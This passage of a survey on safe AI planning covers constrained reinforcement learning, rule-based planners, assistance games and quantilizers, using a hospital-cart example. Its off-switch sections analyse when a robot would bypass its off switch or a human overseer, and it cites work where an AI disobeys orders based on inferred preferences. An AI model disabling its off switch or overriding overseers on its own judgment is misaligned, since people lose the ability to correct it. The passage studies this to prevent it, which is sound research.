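The computer scientist Joseph Sifakis (2026) separates limits from goals without any moral theory. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* distinguishes invariant goals, which an agent must respect continuously, from transient goals, which it reaches and can then set aside. For example, a self-driving car must avoid collisions throughout the trip but only has to park once. It needs both kinds of goal, because it could avoid collisions by never leaving the garage or reach its parking spot after hitting people on the way.

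The standard mathematical form is the constrained Markov decision process. As *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines it, the problem has states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, a reward, and a separate safety cost. The agent looks for a policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi\ J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d,$$

where $J_r$ is the expected total reward, $J_c$ the expected total cost and $d$ the limit. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use this separation for a home-care robot. The reward covers its mission, such as helping someone shower and making breakfast quickly. The constraint covers norms such as medication after breakfast except on fasting days, which they think designers would struggle to express as a reward. Their algorithm finds a policy that obeys the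 norm and that small changes cannot improve, though a better one may exist elsewhere.

For the hospital cart, a penalty of 500 seconds per expected bump brings route A to 60 + 0.10 × 500 = 110 seconds, compared with 90 for route B, so the cart takes B. If building work lengthens B to 200 seconds, the cart takes A, even though A is as dangerous as before. Under a 5% limit on risk instead of a penalty, the cart would still take B.

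Engineers often solve the constrained problem by turning the limit back into a penalty, whose size they let the computer find. They introduce a number $\lambda\ge 0$, the Lagrange multiplier, and form

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi)-d\bigr).$$

The algorithm improves the policy for the current $\lambda$, then updates $\lambda$. It raises $\lambda$ if the expected cost is above the limit and lowers it if the expected cost is below the limit, but never below zero. It repeats both steps until the policy and $\lambda$ converge.

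Suppose the hospital limits the cart's average risk to 5% per trip. Routes A and B tie when 60 + 0.10λ = 90, which gives λ = 300 seconds per bump. When λ is below 300, the cart always takes A, and its 10% risk exceeds the limit, so λ rises. When λ is above 300, the cart always takes B, which has no risk, so λ falls. At 300, the cart can meet the limit exactly by taking each route half the time, for an average of 75 seconds. The multiplier also gives the time saved by loosening the limit. Allowing one more percentage point of risk would save 300 × 0.01 = 3 seconds per trip. If B takes 200 seconds, the tie moves to λ = 1,400. The multiplier adjusts to this change, whereas with the fixed penalty of 500 the cart would always take A and exceed the limit.

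But this solution sends the cart down route A, the risky route, on half its trips. The 5% limit applies only to the average across trips, so a patient who meets the cart on route A still faces a 10% risk. The method can also exceed the limit during training, while λ is settling.

### What different limits permit

*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) separates limits on a running total from limits that hold at every step. For example, the total energy an electric car uses before the next charging station must not exceed what its battery holds, whereas a speed limit applies at every moment. Designers can limit the expected total, or the probability that the total exceeds some amount. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a stricter version, in which the total for a run, with later amounts counting for less, must stay within the limit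 with probability 1.

These limits can disagree about the same routes. Suppose the hospital scores a bruise as 1 injury point and a broken leg as 10.

| Route | What happens | Average points per run | Chance of any injury | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy corridor | 10 runs in 100 bruise someone | 0.1 | 10% | 1 point |
| Steep ramp | 1 run in 100 breaks someone's leg | 0.1 | 1% | 10 points |
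| Long way round | Nobody gets hurt | 0 | 0% | 0 points |

A limit of 0.1 points on average permits all three routes. A 5% limit on the chance of injury rules out the corridor but permits the ramp, where injuries are rarer but worse. A limit of 1 point in any single run permits the corridor and rules out the ramp. Only a rule against any injury in any run excludes both and leaves the long way round.

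Limits on averages are popular partly because standard learning algorithms can handle them, so researchers have looked for averages that guarantee something about individual runs. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigns a penalty of $1-\delta/(T+1)$ to each unsafe step and $-\delta/(T+1)$ to each safe one in a run of $T+1$ steps, so the total is the number of unsafe steps minus $\delta$. If this total averages at most zero across runs, the average number of unsafe steps is at most $\delta$. Every run that goes wrong contains at least one unsafe step, so the chance of such a run is also at most $\delta$.

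The converse does not hold. If 1% of runs go wrong and each of those has 10 unsafe steps, the average is 0.1 unsafe steps per run, so a cost limit with $\delta$ = 5% rejects a policy that a 5% probability limit would accept. A limit on an average can also be too lenient. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) points out that being safe often enough on average over time is necessary for a safe run but not sufficient. In runs of 100 steps, a cart could be safe 99% of the time and still hit someone in every run.

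### When a breach is only possible

A rule against hurting people is hard to apply when a planner can only estimate the probability of harm, as is usually the case. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three ways to apply an absolute rule to an act that might break it. The first forbids any act that has some chance of breaking the rule, which rules out almost everything, since almost any act might hurt someone. The second forbids only acts that are certain to break the rule, so it almost never applies. The third forbids acts whose probability of breaking the rule is above a threshold, such as the cart's 5%.

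A risk threshold can allow two actions separately but forbid them together. Two trips with a 4% risk each pass a 5% limit, but the chance of at least one bump is 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8%, which exceeds it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a harder case by Frank Jackson and Michael Smith. Two skiers are each about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a marksman can stop them only by shooting them. He may shoot a deliberate killer but not someone who is unaware of the danger. The chance that a given skier is innocent may be below the threshold while the chance that at least one of them is innocent is above it. It would then be permissible to shoot each skier with a separate bullet, but not to shoot both with a single bullet.

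Aboodi, Borer and Enoch argued in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008) that the threshold should apply to the risk each person faces, which resolves the skiers' case. Huemer objects that this rule would also favour exposing each member of a crowd to a risk just below the threshold, even if someone would almost surely get hurt, over exposing one person to a risk just above it.

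A planner that keeps replanning runs into the same difficulty. Suppose the cart makes 20 plans during a trip, and the part of each plan that it carries out has a 1% risk. Every plan meets a 5% limit, but the risk for the whole trip is about 18%. A hospital that wants to limit risk per trip or per patient has to keep a running total of the risk, not just check each plan separately.

Designers could avoid thresholds by giving breaches an enormous penalty, but Pruss (2022), in *another thought on consequentializing*, thinks this goes wrong too. In his example, a moral rule is so serious that nobody may break it even to save a million lives, so the penalty for breaking it must outweigh a million lives. An act would save ten thousand people, but there is a 1% chance that the rule forbids it. Since 1% of the penalty outweighs ten thousand lives, the agent must let them die because of a small doubt.

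A penalty can work better if the benefits weighed against it are capped. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, saving lives can never count for more than 100, and killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. No benefit can then justify an act that is certain to kill an innocent person, but a large enough benefit can justify a risk of up to 10%. The hospital could do the same by counting at most 50 seconds of saved time and subtracting 1,000 seconds per expected bump. No time saving would then justify a bump risk above 5%. The penalty acts as a constraint only as long as the cap holds, and the cap makes the planner ignore real differences between benefits above it.

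### Cost limits in learned world models

SafeDreamer, which Weidong Huang and colleagues presented in 2023, applied such limits to the Dreamer family of agents. Its world model predicts a safety cost as well as a reward. In one version, the planner samples action sequences, discards those whose predicted cost exceeds the limit, and ranks the rest by reward. If too few sequences pass, it favors those with the lowest predicted cost instead. Another version trains a policy in imagination and adjusts a Lagrange multiplier during training. In simulated navigation tasks with hazards, SafeDreamer brought the cost close to zero, even when the agent had only camera images.

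Later systems check individual states more closely, as the planner in *Pixels to Proofs* does with its learned checker. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) cites a robot-arm system built on DreamerV3 that computes a safety filter in latent space. The paper's own experiment replaces the numerical cost function with a small body of law.

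### A cube and a forbidden cell

In the experiment by Waldner and colleagues, a simulated robot arm pushes a 9-centimetre cube across a grid of nine cells, each about 13 centimetres wide. The cube starts in one of the outer cells and has to reach the opposite one. The direct path crosses the centre cell, which is off limits. The agent receives a camera image and the position of its arm. A learned world model predicts the latent state after each push, and small networks called probes read the cube's position and the colour of a sign from that state. The planner grows a tree of possible plans up to three pushes long, carries out the first push of the best one, and plans again.

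The agent can earn an exception to the rules. When the sign is yellow, the agent must first take the cube to a checkpoint. If the cube has stayed out of the centre until then, the sign turns green and entering the centre becomes legal. If the cube has already crossed the centre, the sign turns red and the agent must stop.

Waldner and colleagues compared three agents with the same world model and planner. The first ignored the rules and picked the plan that ended nearest the goal. The second added a penalty of 6.7 centimetres, half a cell, for each push that it predicted would break the law. The third pruned such pushes from the planner's tree. Each agent ran 400 episodes, 50 for each of eight pairs of start and goal.

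| Agent | Reached the goal | Kept the whole cube out of the centre when the rule applied |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 99.8% | 11.3% |
| Rules as penalties | 95.8% | 44.8% |
| Rules as pruning | 66.2% | 65.5% |

The last column comes from a later rescoring of the centre-cell rule alone. In the main result, which covers the full set of rules, the pruning agent complied in 64.7% of episodes, 5.9 times as often as the agent with no rules.

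The penalty agent's behaviour follows from the size of its penalty. A push through the centre that brings the cube a full cell (13 centimetres) closer to the goal incurs a penalty of only 6.7 centimetres, so the planner accepts it. Waldner and colleagues report only one penalty size. A larger penalty would presumably have produced fewer breaches, so the comparison shows that a penalty of half a cell was too small, not that penalties in general do worse than pruning.

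Much of the pruning agent's lower success rate comes from its accidental breaches, which turned the sign red and obliged it to stop. It stood still at all 1,311 steps where that duty applied. The penalty agent stood still at 38% of such steps and the agent with no rules never did, so both reached goals that they were legally required to give up.

Pruning removes plans that the agent predicts will be illegal, but the predictions were often wrong. The average error in the cube's position after a push was 3.1 centimetres, almost a quarter of a cell, and the worst 1% of errors were 19 centimetres or more. When the researchers gave the same planner the true positions from the simulator, compliance rose to 93%. Relying on learned perception and prediction had therefore lowered compliance by 28.3 percentage points.

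A safety margin recovered most of the lost compliance. When the agent treated the cube as 4 centimetres larger on each side, compliance rose from 64.7% to 88.7%. Success also rose, because fewer accidental breaches meant fewer red signs. This margin cannot cover an error of 19 centimetres, and the researchers suggest using statistical methods to choose margins that account for the rare large errors.

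Errors also led the agent to find breaches that had not happened. One rule requires it to move the cube out of the centre if the cube is there illegally. The pruning agent concluded that this duty applied 129 times, but in 68 of those cases the cube was not in the centre. For the penalty agent, 57 of 141 such findings were false. The agent then spent time repairing a breach it had not committed, and compliance rates do not measure this.

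The rule "Keep out of the centre cell" could apply to the cube's midpoint or to the whole cube, and to its entire path or only to the places where it comes to rest. Waldner and colleagues rescored the pruning agent's episodes under each reading.

| | Midpoint of the cube | Whole cube |
|---|---|---|
| Entire path | 94.8% | 65.5% |
| At rest only | 97.8% | 83.3% |

The same behaviour was lawful in 97.8% of episodes on the most lenient reading and 65.5% on the strictest, so an engineer's choice of reading can change the result by 32.3 points. Because the researchers only rescored old episodes, the table doesn't show how an agent would behave if it planned around a different reading.

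The agent did respond to the sign. When the centre was forbidden, it moved the cube there in 7.4% of the decisions where it could have, compared with 53.5% when a green sign allowed it. Legal reasoning took 17 milliseconds per decision, while planning took 12.5 seconds per push. The system also logged which rule applied and on what facts. The tests used a simulation with one cube that could not rotate.

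### Exceptions, conflicts and no permitted plan

Waldner and colleagues used defeasible deontic logic, in which one rule can override another. The permission that comes with a green sign overrides the ban on the centre cell, which a list of plain prohibitions could not have expressed. The logic can also specify what an agent must do after breaking a rule, as in "stay out of the centre, and if you are in it, leave", so the agent still has a lawful next step.

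Philosophers disagree about how moral rules accommodate exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on deontology describes one view, in which the full rule against killing contains all its exceptions and the short version is only a reminder. Critics object that this is too convenient, because people tend to add the exceptions after meeting a hard case. Others hold that a rule applies until the harm of following it reaches a threshold, so torturing one person might be permissible to save a thousand people but not to save two. Nobody has a convincing way to set the threshold. If it rises with the seriousness of the wrong, the view may be equivalent to weighing consequences but counting the agent's own acts more heavily. A planner with such a rule would be hard to distinguish from one with a very large penalty for breaking it.

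Engineers can look for some conflicts before deployment by examining the rules themselves, but other conflicts depend on the situation. Jones, Wray and Laird (2026), in *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, simulate a drone ship that must return to base urgently when it learns that a sailor has fallen overboard. It has enough fuel to search for a while. A policy that weighs the rescue against the return performs well on average, but under it the ship sometimes turns for home after spotting the sailor, which breaks a widely held duty. A policy that lets the ship give up the search, but never abandon a sailor it has seen, does almost as well on both goals. In another scenario, pirates attack four merchant ships at once and the drone can protect only one. Ranking duties can't determine which ship to protect, because the drone has the same duty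 to all four. It does best by using a cost function to compare expected losses.

Treating a rule as a strict prohibition can leave an agent with no permitted plan. Jones and Wray (2024), in *Toward Constraint Compliant Goal Formulation and Planning*, gave a simulated warehouse robot the task of patrolling a room without entering a square where someone is standing. They wrote the rule once as a cost and once as a prohibition. With the cost, the robot entered occupied squares whenever going around them had a higher cost. With the prohibition, it went around them, but in one layout the detour took 30 moves, and when the limit was 29 the robot found no plan and did not move.

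Jones and Wray then let the robot relax the prohibition by one person at a time until it found a plan that met the deadline. This method keeps the breach as small as possible, and it is reasonable for a norm of courtesy but would be a poor way to handle a rule against injuring people. The robot could relax the right rule only because its designers had ranked the patrol above personal space.

Stopping is not always safe, since a cart that stops in front of a fire door may be breaking a more important rule than the one that made it stop. In *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, Zhou, Chen and He (2026) argue that a gain in helpfulness should not justify a breach of privacy or safety. They propose a framework, without experiments, that treats questions, refusals and appeals to a human as actions the system can choose like any other. Calling a nurse would then be another possible plan for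 the hospital cart, with its own delay and chance that nobody answers. When the brakes fail on the ramp, there is no time to call, so the hospital has to decide beforehand which rule the cart should break first.

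## Objectives learned from people

Drives, guardrails and legal rules all require someone to write down what matters before the agent acts, and that person will probably leave something out. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who devised the coffee-fetching robot example, concludes that nobody should give a planner a final objective. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* proposes three principles instead: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

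Russell calls the usual approach the "standard model". A person states a goal, such as getting to the airport, and the machine pursues exactly that. In an October 2026 interview reported in InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he said this approach worked in laboratories because people could foresee most of what a robot with few abilities might do. He also said perfectly aligned machines were unattainable and that he regretted using the word "alignment", because people take it to mean building machines that know exactly what we want.

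### Two players and one reward

The *assistance game* turns these principles into mathematics. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a game between a human H and a robot R, with

$$M=\langle S,\{A^H,A^R\},T,\{\Theta,R\},P_0,\gamma\rangle .$$

$S$ is the set of world states, $A^H$ and $A^R$ are the sets of actions available to the human and the robot, and $T$ gives the probability of each next state. The reward $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$ depends on a parameter $\theta$ that represents what the human wants, and $\Theta$ is the set of its possible values. $P_0$ is the starting distribution over states and values of $\theta$, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Both players receive the same reward, but only the human knows $\theta$, so the robot has to infer it from what the human does.

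Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning also infers a reward from behaviour, but it treats the robot as an observer. A robot that watched someone make coffee and adopted the reward it inferred would try to get coffee for itself, whereas in the assistance game its objective is for the person to have coffee. The assistance game also gives the person a reason to teach, because making coffee efficiently may not teach the robot much about where the spare beans are.

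One of the paper's examples shows the value of teaching. A person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$. Suppose $\theta$ = 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples, and the robot initially treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If the person considers only their own two items, they make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot then learns only that $\theta$ is below 0.5, estimates it at 0.25 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot infers that they are nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. This lowers the value of the person's items by 0.02 but raises the value of the robot's by 4.1. Teaching and learning both raise the shared reward, so designers don't have to program either as a separate goal.

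### When a machine gains by leaving its switch alone

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the same idea to the question of whether a robot would let people switch it off. The robot can act at once, bypassing its off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch.

Suppose the hospital cart could save 60 seconds by cutting through a ward at night. It estimates an 80% chance that the staff would welcome the shortcut and a 20% chance that the shortcut would wake patients, which the staff would count as a net loss of 120 seconds. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 120 = 24 seconds on average. If the cart waits for a nurse who always decides correctly, she allows the good trips and stops the bad ones, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 60 = 48 seconds. Leaving its off switch alone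 so that the nurse can decide is therefore worth 24 seconds more to the cart than acting at once.

In general, write $U$ for the action's value to the human and $\pi(U)$ for the probability that the human allows it. The gain from waiting is

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U],0\}.$$

If the human is perfectly rational, $\Delta$ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. But the gain shrinks as the robot becomes more confident, and the robot tolerates fewer human mistakes. The last column below assumes that the nurse makes the wrong decision equally often whether the trip is good or bad.

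| Cart's probability that the shortcut is welcome | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect nurse | Gain from waiting | Nurse's error rate that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 24 s | 48 s | 24 s | 33% |
| 99% | 58.2 s | 59.4 s | 1.2 s | 2% |
| 100% | 60 s | 60 s | 0 s | 0% |

If the cart is 99% confident and the nurse is wrong one time in 20, the cart has a reason to bypass her. The table doesn't account for whether the cart's confidence is justified.

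Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a gentler model of error, in which people mostly go wrong when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the gain becomes

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C),$$

where $\pi'$ measures how much more readily the human allows an action as its value rises, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the switch went off at random, like a lightning strike. The first is the value of the human's judgement, which grows with the robot's uncertainty. The paper's own example of a negative $\Delta$ is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what it should do, and the toddler is a bad judge, so it shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

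Making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve this. A robot that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants is less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. A cart that was completely uncertain about what the staff wanted would have no basis for choosing which trip to propose.

The argument also depends on the human and the robot seeing the same things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) removes that assumption and proves that a robot may then disable its off switch even when the human is perfectly rational. Suppose the cart's camera shows an empty ward tonight, but the nurse can't see this and would stop the cart because the ward is usually full. Waiting is worth 0 and acting is worth 60, so the cart acts. If the camera is wrong, the cart wakes the patients, having bypassed the one person who would have stopped it.

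### A written reward as evidence

People will keep writing rewards, because it is often the quickest way to tell a machine what to do. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the robot should treat the written reward as evidence of what its designer meant. The designer chose a reward that gave good behaviour in the situations they had in mind, so it may provide very little evidence of what they want in other situations.

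Let the reward for a path be a weighted sum of its features, such as the number of grass squares it crosses. The designer writes weights $\tilde w$ for a training world $\tilde M$. The robot's belief that the true weights are $w$ is then

$$P(w\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\ \propto\ P(w)\,\frac{\exp(\beta\,w^{\top}\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)} .$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ is the average features of the paths the robot takes in $\tilde M$ when it follows the written reward, and $P(w)$ is the robot's prior belief about the true weights. The number $\beta$ represents how good the robot assumes the designer is. $\tilde Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over all the rewards the designer might have written. A candidate $w$ for the true weights is therefore more probable if the written reward produces behaviour that scores well under $w$ compared with the behaviour other written rewards would have produced.

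In the paper's example, a designer, Alice, expects her robot to encounter only dirt and grass, so she rewards it for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then encounters lava. No path in the training world crossed lava, so the lava entry of $\tilde\phi$ is zero and the lava weight drops out of the fraction. If the prior treats lava separately from the other terrain, Alice's reward doesn't change the robot's belief about lava. An ordinary planner would give lava a weight of zero because her reward doesn't mention it.

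Even if the robot is uncertain about the reward for lava, it may drive through it. Suppose each step loses 1 point, and a shortcut across two lava squares saves five steps. The robot assigns equal probability to a lava square losing 3 points, having no effect or earning 3 points. The average effect is zero, so a planner that uses the average takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the planner choose the path with the best worst-case score across the plausible rewards. In the worst case, the two lava squares lose 6 points, more than the 5 points the shortcut saves, so the robot goes around.

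The tests used grid maps in which 5% of the squares were lava. With an indicator for each kind of terrain, the method reliably kept the robot out of lava that the written reward would have sent it into. The method also worked when the robot received 50 raw numbers per square, without a lava detector. The task became much harder when Alice's reward depended on a classifier whose only categories were dirt, grass and target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

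A robot that assumes the worst about everything new will also avoid good things, such as a pot of gold. A hospital cart this cautious might refuse to take a new lift that everyone wants it to use. The researchers expected that the robot would need to ask the designer follow-up questions. The method also can't work unless the candidate rewards include something close to the true one. For example, if the robot described terrain only by its colour values, probably no weighting of those values would capture what Alice cares about.

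### Building a house without seeing the plan

For years, researchers solved assistance games only with a handful of possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, set in a simplified version of Minecraft. The grid has 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten types of block, counting air. A person who can see the plan of a house starts building, while the assistant sees only the blocks and the person's actions. Both players gain a point for each correct change and lose a point for each wrong one.

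An assistant trained with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, learned to do almost nothing because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. AssistanceZero separates guessing the house plan from choosing an action. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, suggests moves, and estimates how well the task is going. A tree search then simulates sequences of moves, using the network's predictions for the person's actions. It averages the reward over the possible houses and revises its guess about the house after each simulated move. Planning for the average reward is less reckless here than in the lava example because the assistant can expect to learn from the person as it goes.

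Laidlaw and colleagues compared it with two assistants trained more like today's language models. One predicts what the person will do and does it, much like autocomplete. The other also imitates recordings of an expert helper. The scores below come from tests with a simulated person.

| Assistant | Actions the person needed | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
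| Autocomplete | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation of an expert helper | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then built houses with different helpers. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and a human expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the other wrong ones. Laidlaw and colleagues hope assistance games will replace reinforcement learning from human feedback, but they did not compare AssistanceZero with that method because it did not fit the task easily.

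In a separate test with another simulated person, switching off the tree search after training made no measurable difference. Planning had shaped the network during training, but the finished assistant could act without it, like the fast mode in LeCun's design. The network had also learned to guess plans from training games in which the simulator supplied the right answer. A hospital could not supply such answers, because it has no record of the true preferences of its staff and patients. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest collecting task descriptions, then having one model play the user and another judge whether the task was completed.

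*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adapts the game to language-model agents, which have to decide whether to ask what a user means or proceed with the task. The possible goals are described in ordinary language. The method still requires specifying a model of how the user behaves, and an agent that solves the game gives optimal help only to a user who fits that model.

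*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi et al., 2026) gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for assistance games that repeat many times. In the long run, the human and assistant together get at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward from the best joint strategy. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for a vast class of apparently hard problems. The guarantee requires the human to follow a prescribed algorithm too. The human's preferences may change from round to round, but not in response to the assistant, so the result doesn't cover an assistant that changes what people want.

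### Reading goals out of the world model

A sufficiently good world model would include the people around the agent, and predicting people well may require some representation of their goals. *Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022) proposes using that knowledge to set the agent's objective. Engineers first train a world model only to predict. One program then searches the model for the operator, the person the agent should serve, and estimates how that person would act in many situations. A second program infers a utility function from those actions. Finally, the engineers attach a planner with that function as its objective.

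The second program has to separate what the operator wants from the mistakes the operator makes. It favours utility functions that are simple and that the operator pursues well. In the simplest version, the weight of a utility function $U$ is

$$P(U)\ \propto\ \frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr(\text{a random policy does at least as well on } U)},$$

where $K(U)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $U$. Suppose a nurse delivers medicines but sometimes forgets one on busy mornings. If the goal is "deliver all medicines", perhaps 1 random policy in 1,000 does as well as she does. The goal "deliver all medicines, except one on busy mornings" fits her better, say 1 in 4,000, but takes 10 more bits to write. The better fit multiplies its weight by 4 and the extra length divides it by 1,024. The program concludes that she wants to deliver them all and sometimes forgets.

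Nobody knows how to carry out the first step in a large neural network, and Hibbard's proposal has the same difficulty. The search might also pick a chess program, or even evolution, instead of the operator, because it is a more capable agent with a simpler goal. Vanessa Kosoy's related proposal, PreDCA, narrows the search to agents who caused the AI to exist. The world model's concepts might differ so much from ours that a utility function that is simple in those concepts would look bizarre to us. The researchers had tried the formula only on a very small example, and they later came to see finding agents inside the model as the key difficulty. They also became more worried that learned parts of the system could acquire goals of their own. One reader asked why anyone who could find the operator in a network would still need such elaborate mathematics to identify the operator's preferences.

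### People who make mistakes

All these methods need a model of how people's actions relate to what they want, and people are not rational in the way the simplest models assume. To measure how much this matters, Laidlaw and colleagues trained assistants with eight different models of the human player. The two models that chose nearly optimal moves predicted real people poorly, and the assistants trained with them did worst. The best assistants were trained with models that combined planning with imitation of real players, learned from 18 recorded sessions with five people.

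Designers can learn people's mistakes from data instead of assuming people make none, at least where they can record people pursuing a known goal. They can't do this for values that people can't state, because the goal is then unknown. A good model of human error also gives the agent a reason to disobey. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises a result by Smitha Milli and colleagues showing that when a person is not perfectly rational, a robot that acts on the preferences it has inferred can serve that person better than one that follows orders. Such disobedience is welcome if the inference is right, but a robot that relies on a bad model would disobey just as readily.

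### Machines that stop deferring

A robot can become impossible to correct simply because it starts with the wrong belief. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example with building blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The person adds one block, then the robot adds another. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top.

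Suppose the person wants A and the robot gives A a probability of 20%. The person puts a block at the side. A standard robot assumes that people act as if they were alone, so someone who wanted A would certainly do this, and someone who wanted B would do it half the time. The robot raises its probability for A to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third. It still considers B more likely, so it puts its own block on top. If the person had put their block on top instead, the robot would have ruled out A, so the person has no move that leads to A. The same happens whenever the robot initially gives A a probability below one third, however rational it assumes the person to be.

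Lazarski and Fernández Fisac address this with a robot that treats the move as a deliberate signal. Someone who wanted B could have made that clear by placing the block on top, so the robot infers from a block at the side that the person wants A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this works from any starting belief above zero in games where every goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty. A person who wants B but carelessly places the block at the side will get A. They also accept that the robot may misjudge whether people are signalling, but argue that this approach still gives people more control over the result.

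The same reasoning might help with the off switch. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that an agent that cares about human preferences would treat a request to shut down as a credible signal that changes what it expects to happen if it continues. An agent that preferred to continue may therefore no longer prefer to once it is asked to stop. This helps with an agent that is confident but open to evidence, but not with one that gives no probability to being wrong or has a better source of information than the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself.

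People may also understand too little to correct a very capable machine. Vincent Conitzer's slides *Conceptual Research on AI Safety* compare this to asking a dog whether its owner should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can express a view about dinner, but it doesn't know what the move involves, so it can't correct its owner's mistakes about which country would suit it. A defender of Russell's principles could reply that the owner has watched the dog for years and can choose with its comfort in mind, but this requires trusting the owner's inference.

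### Whose behaviour counts

The assistance game has only one human, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) left groups of people with competing objectives to later work. *Finding Goals in the World Model* also assumes a single operator and calls combining many people's preferences "not too hard". But suppose a nurse wants the cart to bring her medicines quickly and a patient wants to sleep. The cart could learn both preferences perfectly and still not know how many seconds of the nurse's time a night's sleep is worth. People have to set that rate and decide whether the cart learns from the patient at all.

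## Limits on how much and how far a planner optimises

Some researchers expect any objective to be wrong somewhere, whether people hard-code it, constrain it with rules or learn it from behaviour, so they would limit how far a planner pursues it. A slightly wrong objective does little damage until a thorough search finds the rare plan that exploits the mistake. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) supports this view with a theorem about flawed objectives, and also shows that an agent with sufficiently limited abilities can do better by pursuing such an objective than by ignoring it. A designer can limit the search, the target or the time span over which outcomes count.

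### Choosing at random from the best ordinary plans

Jessica Taylor, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. It needs a distribution $D$ of ordinary actions, such as how often human porters take each route through a hospital. The agent ranks the actions by predicted score and keeps the top ones that together make up a fraction $q$ of ordinary behaviour. It then picks one of these at random, with each action's chance proportional to its probability under $D$.

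Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the property that makes this safer than maximising. A kept action becomes $1/q$ times as likely as before, and a discarded one becomes impossible. (The action on the border may keep only part of its share.) If $Q(a)$ is the quantilizer's probability of choosing action $a$, then $Q(a)\le D(a)/q$. Now let $c(a)\ge 0$ be the expected harm from $a$, which the objective may leave out altogether. The quantilizer's expected harm is

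$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\ \le\ \frac1q\sum_a D(a)\,c(a),$$

or at most $1/q$ times the expected harm from ordinary behaviour. If people cause some harm with probability one in a million and $q$ is 1%, the quantilizer causes it with probability at most one in ten thousand. Nobody has to name the harm for the bound to hold. It also doesn't matter whether the harmful plan scores well because of a specification error or because the world model is wrong about it.

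In the hospital cart example, the world model wrongly predicts no risk in the alcove. Porters take the safe route B on 50% of trips, the alcove on 0.1%, and other versions of route A on the rest. Every version of route A, including the alcove, carries a true risk of 10%. The cart ranks the alcove first, route B second and the other versions of route A last.

| Fraction $q$ | Trips through the alcove | Chance of bumping a patient |
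|---|---|---|
| 100% (copies the porters) | 0.1% | 5% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.1% (acts like a maximiser) | 100% | 10% |

At 10%, the cart is safer than either the porters or a maximiser. It uses the objective to avoid the routes the model correctly rates as bad, and it rarely takes the one route the model rates incorrectly.

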